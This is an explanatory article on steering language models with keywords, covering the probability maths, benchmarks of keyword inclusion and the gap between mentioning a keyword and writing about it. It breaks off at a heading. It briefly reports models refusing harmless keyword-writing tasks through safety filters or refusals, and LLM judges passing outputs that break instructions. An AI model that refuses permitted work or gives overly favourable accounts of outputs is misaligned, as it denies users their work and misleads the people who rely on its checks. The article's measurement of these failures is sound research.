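# Keyword-based steering of large language models: how far it reaches and how it fails

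## What steering by keywords is and how a prompt does it

Keyword steering means guiding a large language model's output by putting chosen words in its prompt, the text the model receives as input, without changing the model. Somebody who types "short story, lighthouse, melancholy" into a chatbot is steering by keywords, and so is a program that pulls five words out of a customer's email and pastes them into a template. Keywords can name things the output should contain or be about, or they can name an attribute, a property of the whole text such as its tone or reading level. Choudhury, Kumar and Martin (2025), in *GPT's Devastated (2) and LLaMA's Content (2)*, define the narrowest version of the task as generating a desired sentence that contains the given keywords. They point to its use for people with limited motor control, who can enter three words more easily than a full sentence.

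Suppose a user wants a short story about a grandmother who kept a lighthouse log, the daily record of weather and passing ships, but the model receives only the keyword "lighthouse". The model can respond well to that keyword and still write the wrong story. The keyword's effect on the model's calculations helps explain why.

### One token at a time

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A sampling procedure then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. The probability of a whole text $y$ of $n$ tokens is therefore a product:

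$$p(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_{<i})$$

Here $y_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before the $i$-th. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates a single step with a question about the capital of Australia. A well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability but leaves some for Melbourne, Sydney and Perth. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks one of these other cities. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable candidate, and at high values the probabilities become more equal. The same prompt can therefore lead to different texts, and a keyword changes the probabilities without guaranteeing a particular result.

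With keywords $k$ in the prompt, they enter every factor of the product:

$$p(y \mid k) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, k)$$

The keyword thus affects each token both directly and through the earlier tokens it helped produce. Once "keeper" and "lamp" are in the text, they themselves make the story more likely to turn to the sea. Keskar and colleagues showed how much one word can change the output. They trained a model on texts that each began with a code word, then gave it the same two-word opening, "A knife", under different codes. Under "Horror", the model continued with a scream and a weeping spider, while under "Reviews" it wrote a four-star product review by somebody whose husband cuts up his own meat.

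Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, measured a simpler effect, how much a word's earlier occurrence raises its probability later. They used sentences with many plausible endings, such as "James had to see his doctor about his", which only about 9% of people complete with "rash". The same target word appeared four times, each time in a new sentence, and they tracked the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it. By the fourth appearance, it had risen by 2.11 to 4.12 in models with pre-training only. In natural logarithms, that multiplies the probability by a factor between about 8 and 60. In models further trained to follow instructions, the rise was 0.61 to 1.85, a factor of roughly 2 to 6. These figures do not measure how well a model obeys a keyword, because the word was repeated without any request to use it. They do show that words in the input strongly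 influence later tokens even without a request.

### What an ideal keyword would do

Research on controlled generation has a standard answer to what the new distribution ought to look like, and it comes from Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid k) = \frac{p(y)\, p(k \mid y)}{Z(k)}, \qquad Z(k) = \sum_{y} p(y)\, p(k \mid y)$$

Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, call $p(y)$ the prior, which measures how likely the text is as ordinary, fluent language. The second factor, the likelihood, measures how well the text fits the control target. A good output needs both to be high. If the target is the keyword "lighthouse", a fluent essay on tax law has a low likelihood, and "lighthouse lighthouse lighthouse" has a low prior.

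How likely a text makes a keyword depends on what $k$ means. In inclusion, $k$ means "the word 'lighthouse' occurs in the text". The likelihood is then either one or zero, and a story that mentions a lighthouse on a postcard in its ninth line does as well as a story about a lighthouse. In centring, $k$ means "a reader who had to sum up this text in one word would choose 'lighthouse'". The likelihood for the postcard story is then nearly zero, because the output has to be about the keyword. The formula is the same in both cases, but the ideal texts are very different. A bare keyword in a prompt doesn't specify which of the two the user has in mind.

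The rule also works token by token, in a form that *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024) sets out:

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, k) \propto p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\; p(k \mid y_{\leq t})$$

Each candidate token keeps its ordinary probability, multiplied by the chance that a text which continues this way will end up fitting the keyword. Say the story so far runs "My grandmother kept a". With invented numbers for three candidates, the arithmetic looks like this:

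| Next token | Probability without the keyword | Chance of ending up as a lighthouse story | Product | Share among the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garden | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 5% |
| diary | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 16% |
| light | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 79% |

The word that was least likely becomes the most likely, although it is not the keyword. *FUDGE* (2021), which introduced a control method built on this formula, gives a real example. With "space" as the topic, the system produced the phrase "mysterious ship". "Ship" was not on the topic's word list, but the phrase leads easily to "Earth", which was.

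Nobody can compute the ideal exactly, because the sum $Z(k)$ runs over every possible text. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) explains that even the single-step version needs a sum over all continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length. Some decoding methods estimate the likelihood with a separate classifier. With a prompt, the model instead outputs $p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, k)$ directly, using what it learned in training about which text tends to follow which. This output is not guaranteed to match the ideal.

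There is some evidence that prompts work in a roughly Bayesian way all the same. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a prompt $x$ as evidence about a hidden concept $c$, for instance the personality behind a set of answers. With $c'$ for "anything but $c$", the evidence adds up in logarithms:

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

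In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion parameters, received up to 128 sample answers in the style of a persona such as a psychopath. The experiment measured how often the model's next answer matched that persona. The match rate rose slowly, then steeply around the halfway mark, then levelled off. A model built on the formula predicted held-out probabilities with a correlation of 0.98. Applying this result to a single keyword is an extrapolation from dozens of examples. If it holds, "lighthouse" is a small piece of evidence that makes storms, keepers and shipwrecks more likely to appear in a story. It makes grandmothers or logbooks little more likely, and the model's defaults for short stories determine the rest.

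### Continuing a document or carrying out a request

The effect of a keyword depends on how the model was trained. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pre-training as learning to predict what comes next in a document, such as a novel, news article or forum thread. A model with only this training is a base model, and for a base model a keyword is a clue about the kind of document it appears in. "Lighthouse" might open an encyclopaedia entry, a list of photo tags or a hotel advertisement. Even "Write a short story about a lighthouse" may not produce a story, because the model may continue it as a school worksheet, where one exercise often follows another.

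Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave Axios an example of this for *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the base model GPT-3 might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if the request were a line on a random web page. InstructGPT, an instruction-tuned version, replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back.

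Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to answer requests rather than just continue documents. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts and rank competing outputs. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to give answers that the second model scored highly. The contractors preferred the resulting model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

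After such training, a model can treat a keyword by itself as a request. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of a user who types only "alligator and crocodile" and gets back a description and comparison of the two animals. By the same logic, "lighthouse" alone should produce an explanation of lighthouses, while "Write a short story. Keyword: lighthouse" should produce a story that uses the keyword.

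Marks and colleagues argue that an instruction-tuned model still predicts text, as a base model does, and that this text is a helpful assistant's reply in a dialogue. On that view, the conditional probability above still applies, with the whole dialogue in place of $k$. But Ren and Wang found a difference beyond format. In base models, the boost from an earlier word was as strong after seven intervening sentences as after one, while in instruction-tuned models it faded with distance. In a separate task, sorting words into living and nonliving, repetition made the largest instruction-tuned Qwen model do worse. When the researchers disabled the parts of the network that look up earlier occurrences of a word, the effect shrank sharply in base models only. An instruction-tuned model seems to depend more on the context around a keyword than on the keyword's mere presence.

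### Four places where steering can fail

Steering by keywords takes four stages to get from what a user wants to what the user accepts: the intent, the control signal, the generation and the check. The control signal is the set of keywords or attributes that the model receives, and much of the trouble with steering comes from treating this signal as if it were the intent.

A user's intent can be unclear even before they prompt a model. The user who wants the lighthouse story may not have decided whether it is about the grandmother or about what she wrote down, or whether a story in which she burns the log on page one would do. Choosing keywords will not settle these questions for them.

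The control signal can then omit things the user does know, as "lighthouse" omits both the grandmother and the log. If a program picked the word from a longer request, the omission is an extraction error. Even the right words can carry too little information. Sasazawa, Morishita and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling keywords and their positions in text generation*, argue that a list of keywords leaves out how important each one is. They had a model summarise a news story about a dog that survived being hit by a car and buried. With the phrase "true miracle dog" at the start of the summary, it read like a headline, and with the phrase at the end, it told the events in order.

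At the generation stage, the model may leave a keyword out or mention it only in passing. Sasazawa and colleagues tested a small GPT-2 model on single keywords taken from existing five-sentence stories. The model's story contained the keyword 0.5% of the time when the input left it out and 53% of the time when the input included it. Newer models do much better. Choudhury and colleagues found that GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 stuck very well to the three keywords they were given.

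Finally, a person or a program has to check the result. The simplest way is to search for the keywords and report coverage (the share of them that appear) or instance success (whether all of them do). Choudhury and colleagues give an example of what this search misses. A model received the keywords "finals", "semester" and "math", along with an emoji for anxiety, and wrote "I'm so happy I passed my math finals this semester!" The sentence contains every keyword but expresses the wrong emotion. Checking an attribute such as emotion usually takes a classifier, which can also be wrong. Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, note that researchers often judge sentiment in chat or news text with classifiers trained on film reviews.

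Suppose the model returns a well-made tale of a young keeper who saves a ship in a storm. The story is about a lighthouse and passes the word search, but it isn't the story the user wanted. This departure from the intended subject is called drift, and here the fault is in the control signal, because the prompt left out the grandmother and her log. A better model or a second attempt would probably produce another fine story about another keeper. If the prompt had included those details and the model had still produced the same tale, the fault would be in generation, and trying again would make sense.

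### From control codes to plain requests

Attempts to build sentences around given words go back at least to the grammar-based systems of the late 1980s. The modern line starts with Keskar and colleagues' CTRL in 2019, which used codes taken from the structure of its training data, such as "Wikipedia", "Reviews" and the names of Reddit forums. The codes worked, but there were only about 50 of them, and *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) found none for "Military" or "Space", two of its seven test topics. *CTRLsum* (He, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) replaced the fixed codes with free lists of keywords. It fine-tuned a summarisation model on documents with keywords in front, taken automatically from words that the document shared with its reference summary. A user could then put any basketball player's name in front of a match report and get a summary about that player. At this point,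 plain phrasing such as "a summary focused on [entity] is:" worked less well than the bare name.

Instruction tuning reversed that order. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT models were now the default on its commercial interface. Researchers also began to rewrite constraints as ordinary instructions and fine-tune models on them, an approach that the survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) credits to InstructCTG. Ashok and Póczos were surprised to find that plain requests outperformed specialised control methods on most tasks. When Mistral Instruct was simply asked to continue a text with positive sentiment, human raters scored it 8.11 out of 10, compared with 7.49 for the same model under FUDGE and 8.04 for a human writer. The survey *From Instruction to Output* (2026) presents prompting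 as a way to control style, structure and content without retraining. In Ashok and Póczos's tests, however, prompting was weakest at controlling structure. Requests for an exact number of words or nouns often failed, though they are easy for a person.

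## Getting a requested word into the text

Models seldom fail to include a single requested word. They often miss words when a prompt asks for many at once or combines them with other demands, though the reported miss rate depends on how a study counts misses.

### Coverage and instance success

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer*, use two measures. Let $X$ be the set of requested keywords and $Y$ the set of words in the output:

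$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|X|}, \qquad \text{instance success} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } X \subseteq Y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A text that contains nine of ten requested words scores 0.9 on coverage and 0 on instance success. Researchers average each score over many texts. Coverage suits a web page that should mention twenty search terms, because one missing term matters little. For a patient profile, instance success is the better measure, because the missing word may be an allergy.

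The gap between average coverage and the instance success rate grows as the list gets longer. Suppose each of $n$ keywords appears with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then average coverage is $p$ for a list of any length, while the chance that all $n$ appear is $p^n$. With $p = 0.98$, coverage stays at 98%, but the share of texts containing every keyword falls from about 82% for ten keywords to about 67% for twenty and roughly one in 24,000 for 500.

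Real misses need not be independent. Without that assumption, $p$ only sets limits:

$$1 - n(1-p) \;\leq\; P(\text{instance success}) \;\leq\; p$$

With twenty keywords and 98% coverage, instance success can be anywhere from 60% to 98%. It is 98% if the model includes every keyword in 98% of its texts and refuses to write the other 2%, and 60% if no text misses more than one keyword.

Both measures also depend on what counts as an appearance of the word. Several of the tests below count only the exact word, so "customers" does not satisfy a request for "customer". That rule is right when the word is a legal term, but too strict when the user just wants customers mentioned.

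### Short lists in 2024

Li and colleagues tested five models that are now long out of date, and their paper is useful today mainly for showing how models came to leave out requested words. They began with CommonGen, which gives a model a set of everyday concepts to combine in one sentence. GPT-4 used every concept 95% of the time and GPT-3.5 91%, compared with 63% for LLaMA3-8b and 55% for LLaMA2-13b.

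With concepts drawn at random, GPT-3.5's instance success fell from 98% for lists of three words to 13% for lists of fifteen. A longer list gives the model more chances to miss a word, but that explains only a small part of the drop. If misses are independent, 98% success on three words means about 99.3% per word, and at that rate about 90% of the texts with fifteen requested words would have succeeded. A 13% success rate implies only about 87% per word. So each word was less likely to appear when the list was longer, perhaps because fifteen unrelated words are hard to fit into one sentence.

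Changing the decoding settings made little difference. Li and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.05 to 1, along with two settings that limit which tokens can be sampled, and coverage of ten-word lists changed by at most about four percentage points. If unlucky sampling had caused most of the misses, a temperature near zero should have removed many of them.

Models had particular trouble with compound words. Given five-word lists that mixed compounds such as "jellyfish" with ordinary words (200 of each in total), GPT-4 included 92% of the ordinary words but only 58% of the compounds, and split the other 42% into their parts. LLaMA-13b split 65% of the compounds. The researchers suspect that tokenization is the cause, but they did not test this. Splitting a compound can also change what the text is about. Given "courthouse", "build" and "attract", a model wrote about a basketball player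 who hosted a tournament at the court beside his house.

When writing recipes, models tended to begin by naming a dish. With five ingredients this seemed to help, because the ingredients could be worked into the dish. With fifteen, the first sentence usually covered only a few of them, and the recipe left out others. LLaMA2-13b's instance success fell from 89% with five ingredients to 17% with fifteen, and GPT-4's was only 45% with fifteen.

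The remedy that Li and colleagues propose, divide and conquer, works like this:

1. The model writes a sentence from the full list.
2. A program checks which keywords the sentence contains and crosses them off.
3. The model writes a new sentence from the remaining keywords only.
4. The model merges the new sentence with the earlier text.
5. The loop repeats until no keyword is left or it reaches a set limit.

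With fifteen keywords, LLaMA2-7b failed on about 96% of requests in a single attempt and on about 3% with a limit of four rounds. Discarding failed texts and starting again helped far less. A rough calculation, again assuming independence, shows why. A 4% success rate means each word has about an 81% chance of appearing. Five fresh attempts then have only an 18% chance of producing at least one text with all fifteen words. If each attempt has to supply only the words still missing, the chance of having all fifteen after five attempts is more than 99%.

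This assumes that merging loses nothing. Five volunteers rated the coherence of merged texts at 4.88 out of 5, compared with 4.94 for ordinary ones, but they rated only 20 texts of each kind, all from GPT-4o. The check therefore gives little evidence about the weaker models, which gained the most from the method. The extra rounds also require more calls to the model.

### Five hundred words in a business report

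Once models could handle twenty words, researchers needed longer lists. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model must write a professional business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words. They drew the words from annual reports that American companies file with the securities regulator, removed near-synonyms, and kept the 500 terms that were hardest for a small model to predict. Each prompt listed its words as separate instructions to "include the exact word". Twenty models from seven providers each wrote five reports at every list length, which increased in steps of ten.

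The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, covered about 69% of the words at 500 (the paper's abstract gives 68%). These are the coverage figures for six of the twenty:

| Model | 50 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.6% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| o3 (high effort) | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| Grok 3 | 100% | 98.8% | 86.2% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.8% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
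| GPT-4o | 82.8% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.4% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

Jaroslawicz and colleagues distinguish three patterns of decline. In the first, threshold decay, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which both reason at length before answering, stayed almost perfect up to 150 or more requested words and then declined. In the second, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined at a roughly steady rate. In the third, exponential decay, models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout lost most of their coverage early and then levelled off somewhere between 7% and 15%. The score also counts words that a business report would contain anyway, so some of this remaining coverage may be chance.

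These figures also measure coverage, and instance success would be lower. When 100 words were requested, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed fewer than two per report on average, but if the misses were independent, only about one report in five would have contained all 100. The researchers also retried a prompt whenever the model refused, pasted in a bare list of words or wrote something incoherent.

Most of the errors were omissions. The researchers also counted altered forms, such as "strategic" for "strategy", and with short lists many models altered about as many words as they omitted. With lists of 500 words, Llama 4 Scout omitted 35 words for every one it altered, while o3 omitted about six. The true proportion of altered forms may be somewhat higher, because the program recorded one only if the text contained at least the first 80% of the requested word. It would miss one of the paper's own examples,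 "accountable" for "accountability", because the two words share too few letters.

For most models, the reports' coherence, which o4-mini scored out of ten, barely changed as the keyword lists grew. The exceptions were o3 and o4-mini itself, whose scores fell below 6, the researchers' threshold for a plausible business report. Both wrote unusually short reports. Given 500 keywords, o3 produced only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a keyword. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because Grok 3 wrote reports about as short and stayed coherent.

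At medium effort, o4-mini took an average of 436 seconds at 250 words but only 29 seconds at 500, while its coverage fell from 87% to 34%. The drop may be due more to the model cutting its reasoning short than to difficulty keeping track of 500 words.

### Five thousand words in 2026

Less than a year after IFScale appeared, newer models could include all 500 of its words. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI applications, reran the test in May 2026 and published the results in a blog post, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. It first repeated the original experiment on three of the old models, whose results came within three percentage points of the 2025 figures on short lists and within about ten at 500 words. It then tested newer models and had to extend the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find their limits.

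GPT-5.5 did best, with 99% coverage on lists of up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip at 4,000. On longer lists, it sometimes stopped partway through the report with a message that the request exceeded practical response limits. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000 words, but on longer lists it often used its entire output allowance on internal reasoning and produced little or no report.

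The more words a prompt to Claude Opus 4.7 contained, the more often some combination of them triggered a safety filter and caused the request to be refused. Arize removed suspicious words with a moderation tool and retried many times. The reports that Opus 4.7 did write included only about half of the requested words when there were 5,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed most like the 2025 models. It began omitting words at around 750 and left out nearly half of them at 2,000.

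The improvement is clearly large, but the exact limits are less certain. Arize described its evidence as preliminary and planned a formal paper. It made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro across all list lengths. Including 99% of 5,000 requested words still leaves out about 50, so hardly any of those reports can have been complete.

A numbered list is also about the easiest form in which to request words. Liu, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents*, tested keywords inside ordinary rules. Programmers often give a coding agent a file of standing instructions, which it loads at the start of every session. Liu and colleagues collected 3,200 such instructions from public projects. For most of them, they added a check that the reply had to contain one rare word from the instruction, in some cases two or three times. Many of the rules applied only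 to one kind of text, such as an email. The model then had to write 900 to 1,200 words of a stated kind.

With a file of 40 rules, Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed 91% of those that applied. When the same rules were in a file of 3,200, it followed 5%, about what chance would produce. The 5% is partly an effect of the set-up, because about 850 rules applied and a 1,200-word reply has no room for them all. But there was a real shortfall in a test with 200 rules, where about 53 applied and Sonnet 5.5 followed only about 19. Even much older models can put 50 listed words into a report, but here the model also had to work out which rules applied and what they required. The experiment does not separate those two difficulties.

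A model probably has no single limit on how many words it can handle. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, tried to measure one for GPT-4o mini by giving it rules that each replaced one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could follow 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 with the densest texts. In IFScale, the same model included 94% of the requested words when given 10 and only 66% when given 50.

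### Position in the list

Li and colleagues tested whether a keyword's position in the list affects how often a model includes it. They took 100 sets of keywords at each of six list lengths from 3 to 20, shuffled each set 20 times and recorded how often the word in each position appeared in the output. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA2-13b favoured words early in the list, while LLaMA2-7b favoured late ones. The paper's text also lists LLaMA3-8b among the models that favoured late words, but its graph for that model shows coverage falling from the first position to the last.

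Jaroslawicz and colleagues compared the error rate in the last third of the list with that in the first third. The two rates were almost the same when the list had few words. The gap was usually widest at around 150 to 200 words, but it peaked earlier for some models. GPT-4.1 mini, for instance, missed late words 3.4 times as often as early ones at 100 words. Above 300 words, most ratios of late to early error rates settled between 1.0 and 1.5, which the researchers interpreted as a change from selective to uniform failure.

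That convergence is partly arithmetic. A model that misses 80% of the early words can miss at most 100% of the late ones, so its ratio of late to early misses cannot exceed 1.25. A preference for early words may well persist in very long lists without showing up in this measure. Liu and colleagues counted successes instead and found a preference for early rules in a file of 800, where Sonnet 5.5 followed 14% of the applicable rules in the first fifth and 6% of those in the rest.

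The order of constraints hardly matters in a short prompt to a current model. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, shuffled up to 12 constraints for 15 models and found almost no correlation between a constraint's position and whether the model met it. In a prompt with hundreds of items, though, it makes sense to put the important words first.

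### Keywords alongside other demands

Real requests rarely consist of keywords alone. In one of Vasileva's prompts, the model must write an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e", using no word longer than eight letters, and including "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Her test combines up to twelve constraints from 36 types, and a program checks each one.

A request to include set words was among the most reliably met of the 36 requests. Models met it 98% of the time when it stood alone and 80% of the time on average across all combinations, compared with 100% and 54% for an exact number of sentences. This makes sense because a required word can go anywhere and still counts as the text continues, while any later sentence can spoil a sentence count. When Vasileva gave models impossible pairs, such as including "telephone" while avoiding the letter "e", they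 kept the required word in 73% of cases and never managed to avoid the letter.

The combined results were much worse. Averaged over all types and models, the share of constraints met when a prompt contains $k$ of them follows a simple curve:

$$\text{share met} \approx 0.72 \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

With eight constraints, each was met 41% of the time on average, and only 5.7% of outputs met all eight. If each constraint had an independent 41% chance of being met, fewer than one output in a thousand would meet all eight. The observed figure is probably higher because the average mixes very different models, from GPT-5.5, which met 80% of constraints overall, to Kimi K2.6, which met 16%. Within each model, failures were close to independent. The main exceptions were constraints that depend on the same feature of the text, so one wrong sentence count breaks several at once.

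GPT-5.5, the strongest of the 15 models, met all the constraints in fewer than half of its outputs once there were seven. Yet the same model fitted 99% of 5,000 listed words into a report. A high score on keyword lists is therefore a poor guide to how the model will handle three keywords, a word limit and a fixed format together.

Some of the measured failures came from refusals or output limits. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer in about half of the solvable cases they failed. Claude Opus 4.7 moved from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, because its reasoning had been using up the tokens it needed for the answer.

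### Rewording the request

A user who gets all the requested words once may not get them again after rephrasing the request slightly. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote nine variants of each prompt in IFEval, a standard set of 541 prompts with 25 types of checkable rule, of which keywords are only one. Three variants changed only the wording, three added a harmless demand, and three altered the task or the rule itself, for instance from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model passed only if it satisfied the original and all nine variants.

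GPT-5 met the rules in 95.9% of the original prompts but passed only 78.4% of the complete groups. The weakest model, Qwen3-0.6B, dropped from 58.0% to 22.2%. Rewording caused the fewest failures. GPT-5 passed 90.4% of groups made up of the original and its three rewordings, and 86.5% of groups whose variants added a demand.

The drop is less alarming than it looks, because passing all ten prompts is another all-or-nothing score. If ten unrelated prompts each succeeded 95.9% of the time, all ten would succeed only 66% of the time. GPT-5 does better than that, at 78.4%, so its failures cluster on certain requests. The finding still matters to somebody with one prompt to get right, because a single successful trial does not guarantee that a close variant will work.

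Trying again helps if a program can pick out a good answer. Dong and colleagues let models write several answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them passed. With three answers per prompt, the small Qwen3-4B overtook LLaMA-3.3-70B, the most reliable open model in their comparison. With combined constraints, Vasileva found that five attempts produced only about two-fifths of the gain that independent attempts would have given. The model tended to break the same constraints each time, even though the wording differed. Asking for a plan first didn't help.

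### When a model does the checking

For all these results, a program checked the output. Many developers instead use a second language model to judge whether the output meets the request, and its judgement can be far too favourable. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's judgements with a program's checks of the same outputs. With five instructions per prompt, 57% of outputs met all of them according to the program, and 82% according to GPT-4o. With ten instructions, the figures were 21% and 66%.

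A judge can produce a gap this large by overlooking a few violations. An output fails if it breaks any one instruction, so a judge that misses the only violation counts a failure as a success, and each added instruction is another chance to miss one. If failures are independent, 21% success on ten instructions corresponds to about 86% on each one, and 66% corresponds to about 96%. The judge would then wrongly pass about one instruction in ten.

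Harada and colleagues measured the gap but did not trace its causes, some of which are easy to guess. A program checks the text character by character, whereas a judge model processes it as tokens and may miss exact wording. It may pass a report about customers and their needs as containing the word "customer" when only the plural occurs. Counting words is even harder for a judge model, since a text of 380 words looks much like one of 400. There is no reason to use a judge model to check for inclusion, because a word search is exact and takes less compute.

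### A report without a subject

A word search is exact, but it tests only whether a keyword appears, not whether the text is about it. IFScale has models write a business report without giving them a subject. With 500 required keywords, Grok 3 wrote about an invented company, TechNova Solutions, which within a few paragraphs has a battery factory, quantum computing research, industrial robots and a neural interface for biotechnology. The sentences are fluent and include the keywords, but the company is there only to fit them in. GPT-5.5 broke off its report with a message about 4,000 required terms and a coherent structure, which was a reasonable objection.

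## The difference between mentioning a keyword and writing about it

The IFScale prompts asked only that the reports include certain words, so the reports didn't need a subject. But somebody who types "lighthouse" as a keyword may want a story about a lighthouse.

A text is centred on a keyword if a reader who hasn't seen the prompt would say that it is mainly about that thing. To measure this, give the text $y$ to a group of readers, along with a list $C$ of possible subjects that includes the keyword $k$:

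$$c(k, y) = \frac{\text{readers who choose } k \text{ from } C}{\text{all readers}}$$

The text counts as centred on $k$ if this share passes a threshold such as one half. The result depends on which alternatives are on the list. For a story about a lighthouse keeper who saves a ship, everybody will choose "lighthouse" if the only alternative is "tax law", but many would choose "courage" if the list offered it.

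Mentioning a keyword is neither necessary nor sufficient for writing about it. A story about an office dispute that ends with a lighthouse on a postcard mentions the keyword "lighthouse" but is about the dispute. A description of a white tower on a rock, with a lamp, winding stairs and ships that steer by it, is about a lighthouse even if the word never appears.

A very short text that mentions a keyword is usually about it, because a ten-word question has much less room for a passing mention than a thousand-word story. In *Ask To The Point*, Liu, Huang and Chang (2023) assembled a set of questions that each centre on one entity, such as a person or an organisation. Each asks about some aspect of the entity, and the entity is not itself the answer, as in "When did Beyoncé become popular?" They chose the questions from an existing collection by checking mentions, keeping a question if it named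 the subject of the Wikipedia article behind it or had exactly one entity in common with the passage. When they checked 50 of the chosen questions by hand, 46 were centred on the entity.

### Subject, ingredient or setting

A keyword can be the subject of a text, an ingredient to include somewhere in it, or its setting. The prompt "Short story, lighthouse" fits a story about a lighthouse's last night before automation, one in which a detective finds a letter inside a lighthouse, and one about two brothers who live in a lighthouse and quarrel over a will. The keyword alone doesn't specify which role the lighthouse should have.

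A passing mention is a failure only if the user wanted the keyword to be the subject. One line about saffron is enough for a recipe, and one sentence can set a whole quarrel in a lighthouse. The postcard story would disappoint a user who wanted a lighthouse as the setting, but only because it takes place in an office, and mentioning the postcard again wouldn't change that.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and give a keyword too much space. Sasazawa and colleagues asked their small story model to use "dealership" about a third of the way through a five-sentence story. The model used it in three of the five sentences, and in the last of these, the narrator was glad to have gone to the dealership. The researchers suspect that the model relied too heavily on its keywords because it had nothing else to work from.

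Some systems are designed to use a keyword without making it the main subject. *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (2025) describes software that adapts a textbook to a student's interests by rewriting only the suitable passages, so that an example of Newton's third law involves basketball for one student and art for another. The chapter should still be about Newton's third law, so a check that requires it to focus on "basketball" would wrongly count it as a failure.

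### Four tests on four awkward texts

There are several ways to test for centring, and each gives a wrong answer for some texts. The table applies four of them to invented texts for the keyword "lighthouse". The last test repeats the request with "windmill" in place of "lighthouse" and compares the results.

| Text | Centred? | Delete the sentences that name it | Ask a reader for the subject | Look for related words | Ask for a windmill instead |
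|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An office dispute that ends with a lighthouse on a postcard | No | The story survives | "An office dispute" | Hardly any | One word changes |
| A description of a lighthouse that never names it | Yes | There is nothing to delete | "A lighthouse" | Many | Everything changes |
| Two brothers quarrel over a will in a lighthouse | No | The quarrel survives | "A quarrel over a will" | Many | The scenery changes |
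| The word "lighthouse" forty times | No | Nothing is left | "A lighthouse" | None | Every word changes |

The deletion test gives the wrong answer for the second and fourth texts. The search for related words gives the wrong answer for the brothers' quarrel, which is full of lamps, stairs and waves. The text that repeats the word passes every test except the search for related words. A real system produced a text of this kind, described below, so the example is not as unfair as it may look.

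### Deleting the keyword's sentences

Deletion works badly if it removes only the sentences that contain the keyword. In *ENTSUM*, Maddela, Kulkarni and Preoţiuc-Pietro (2022) had annotators read news articles and mark every sentence relevant to a given person or organisation. On average, 5.80 sentences were relevant, but only 3.95 named the entity. Deleting the sentences with the name would leave at least 1.85 relevant ones, nearly a third.

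A better version also deletes sentences that refer to the keyword as "it" or "the tower", and any that make no sense without the keyword. This takes human judgement, but people seem to judge consistently. In the EntSUM annotation, all three annotators agreed on 88% of the sentences.

Deleting the passages that mention a keyword shows whether a text depends on it, which isn't quite the same as being about it. For example, the solution to a murder mystery may not make sense without the one sentence that reveals a bloodstained candlestick, even though the mystery isn't about candlesticks.

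### Asking a reader

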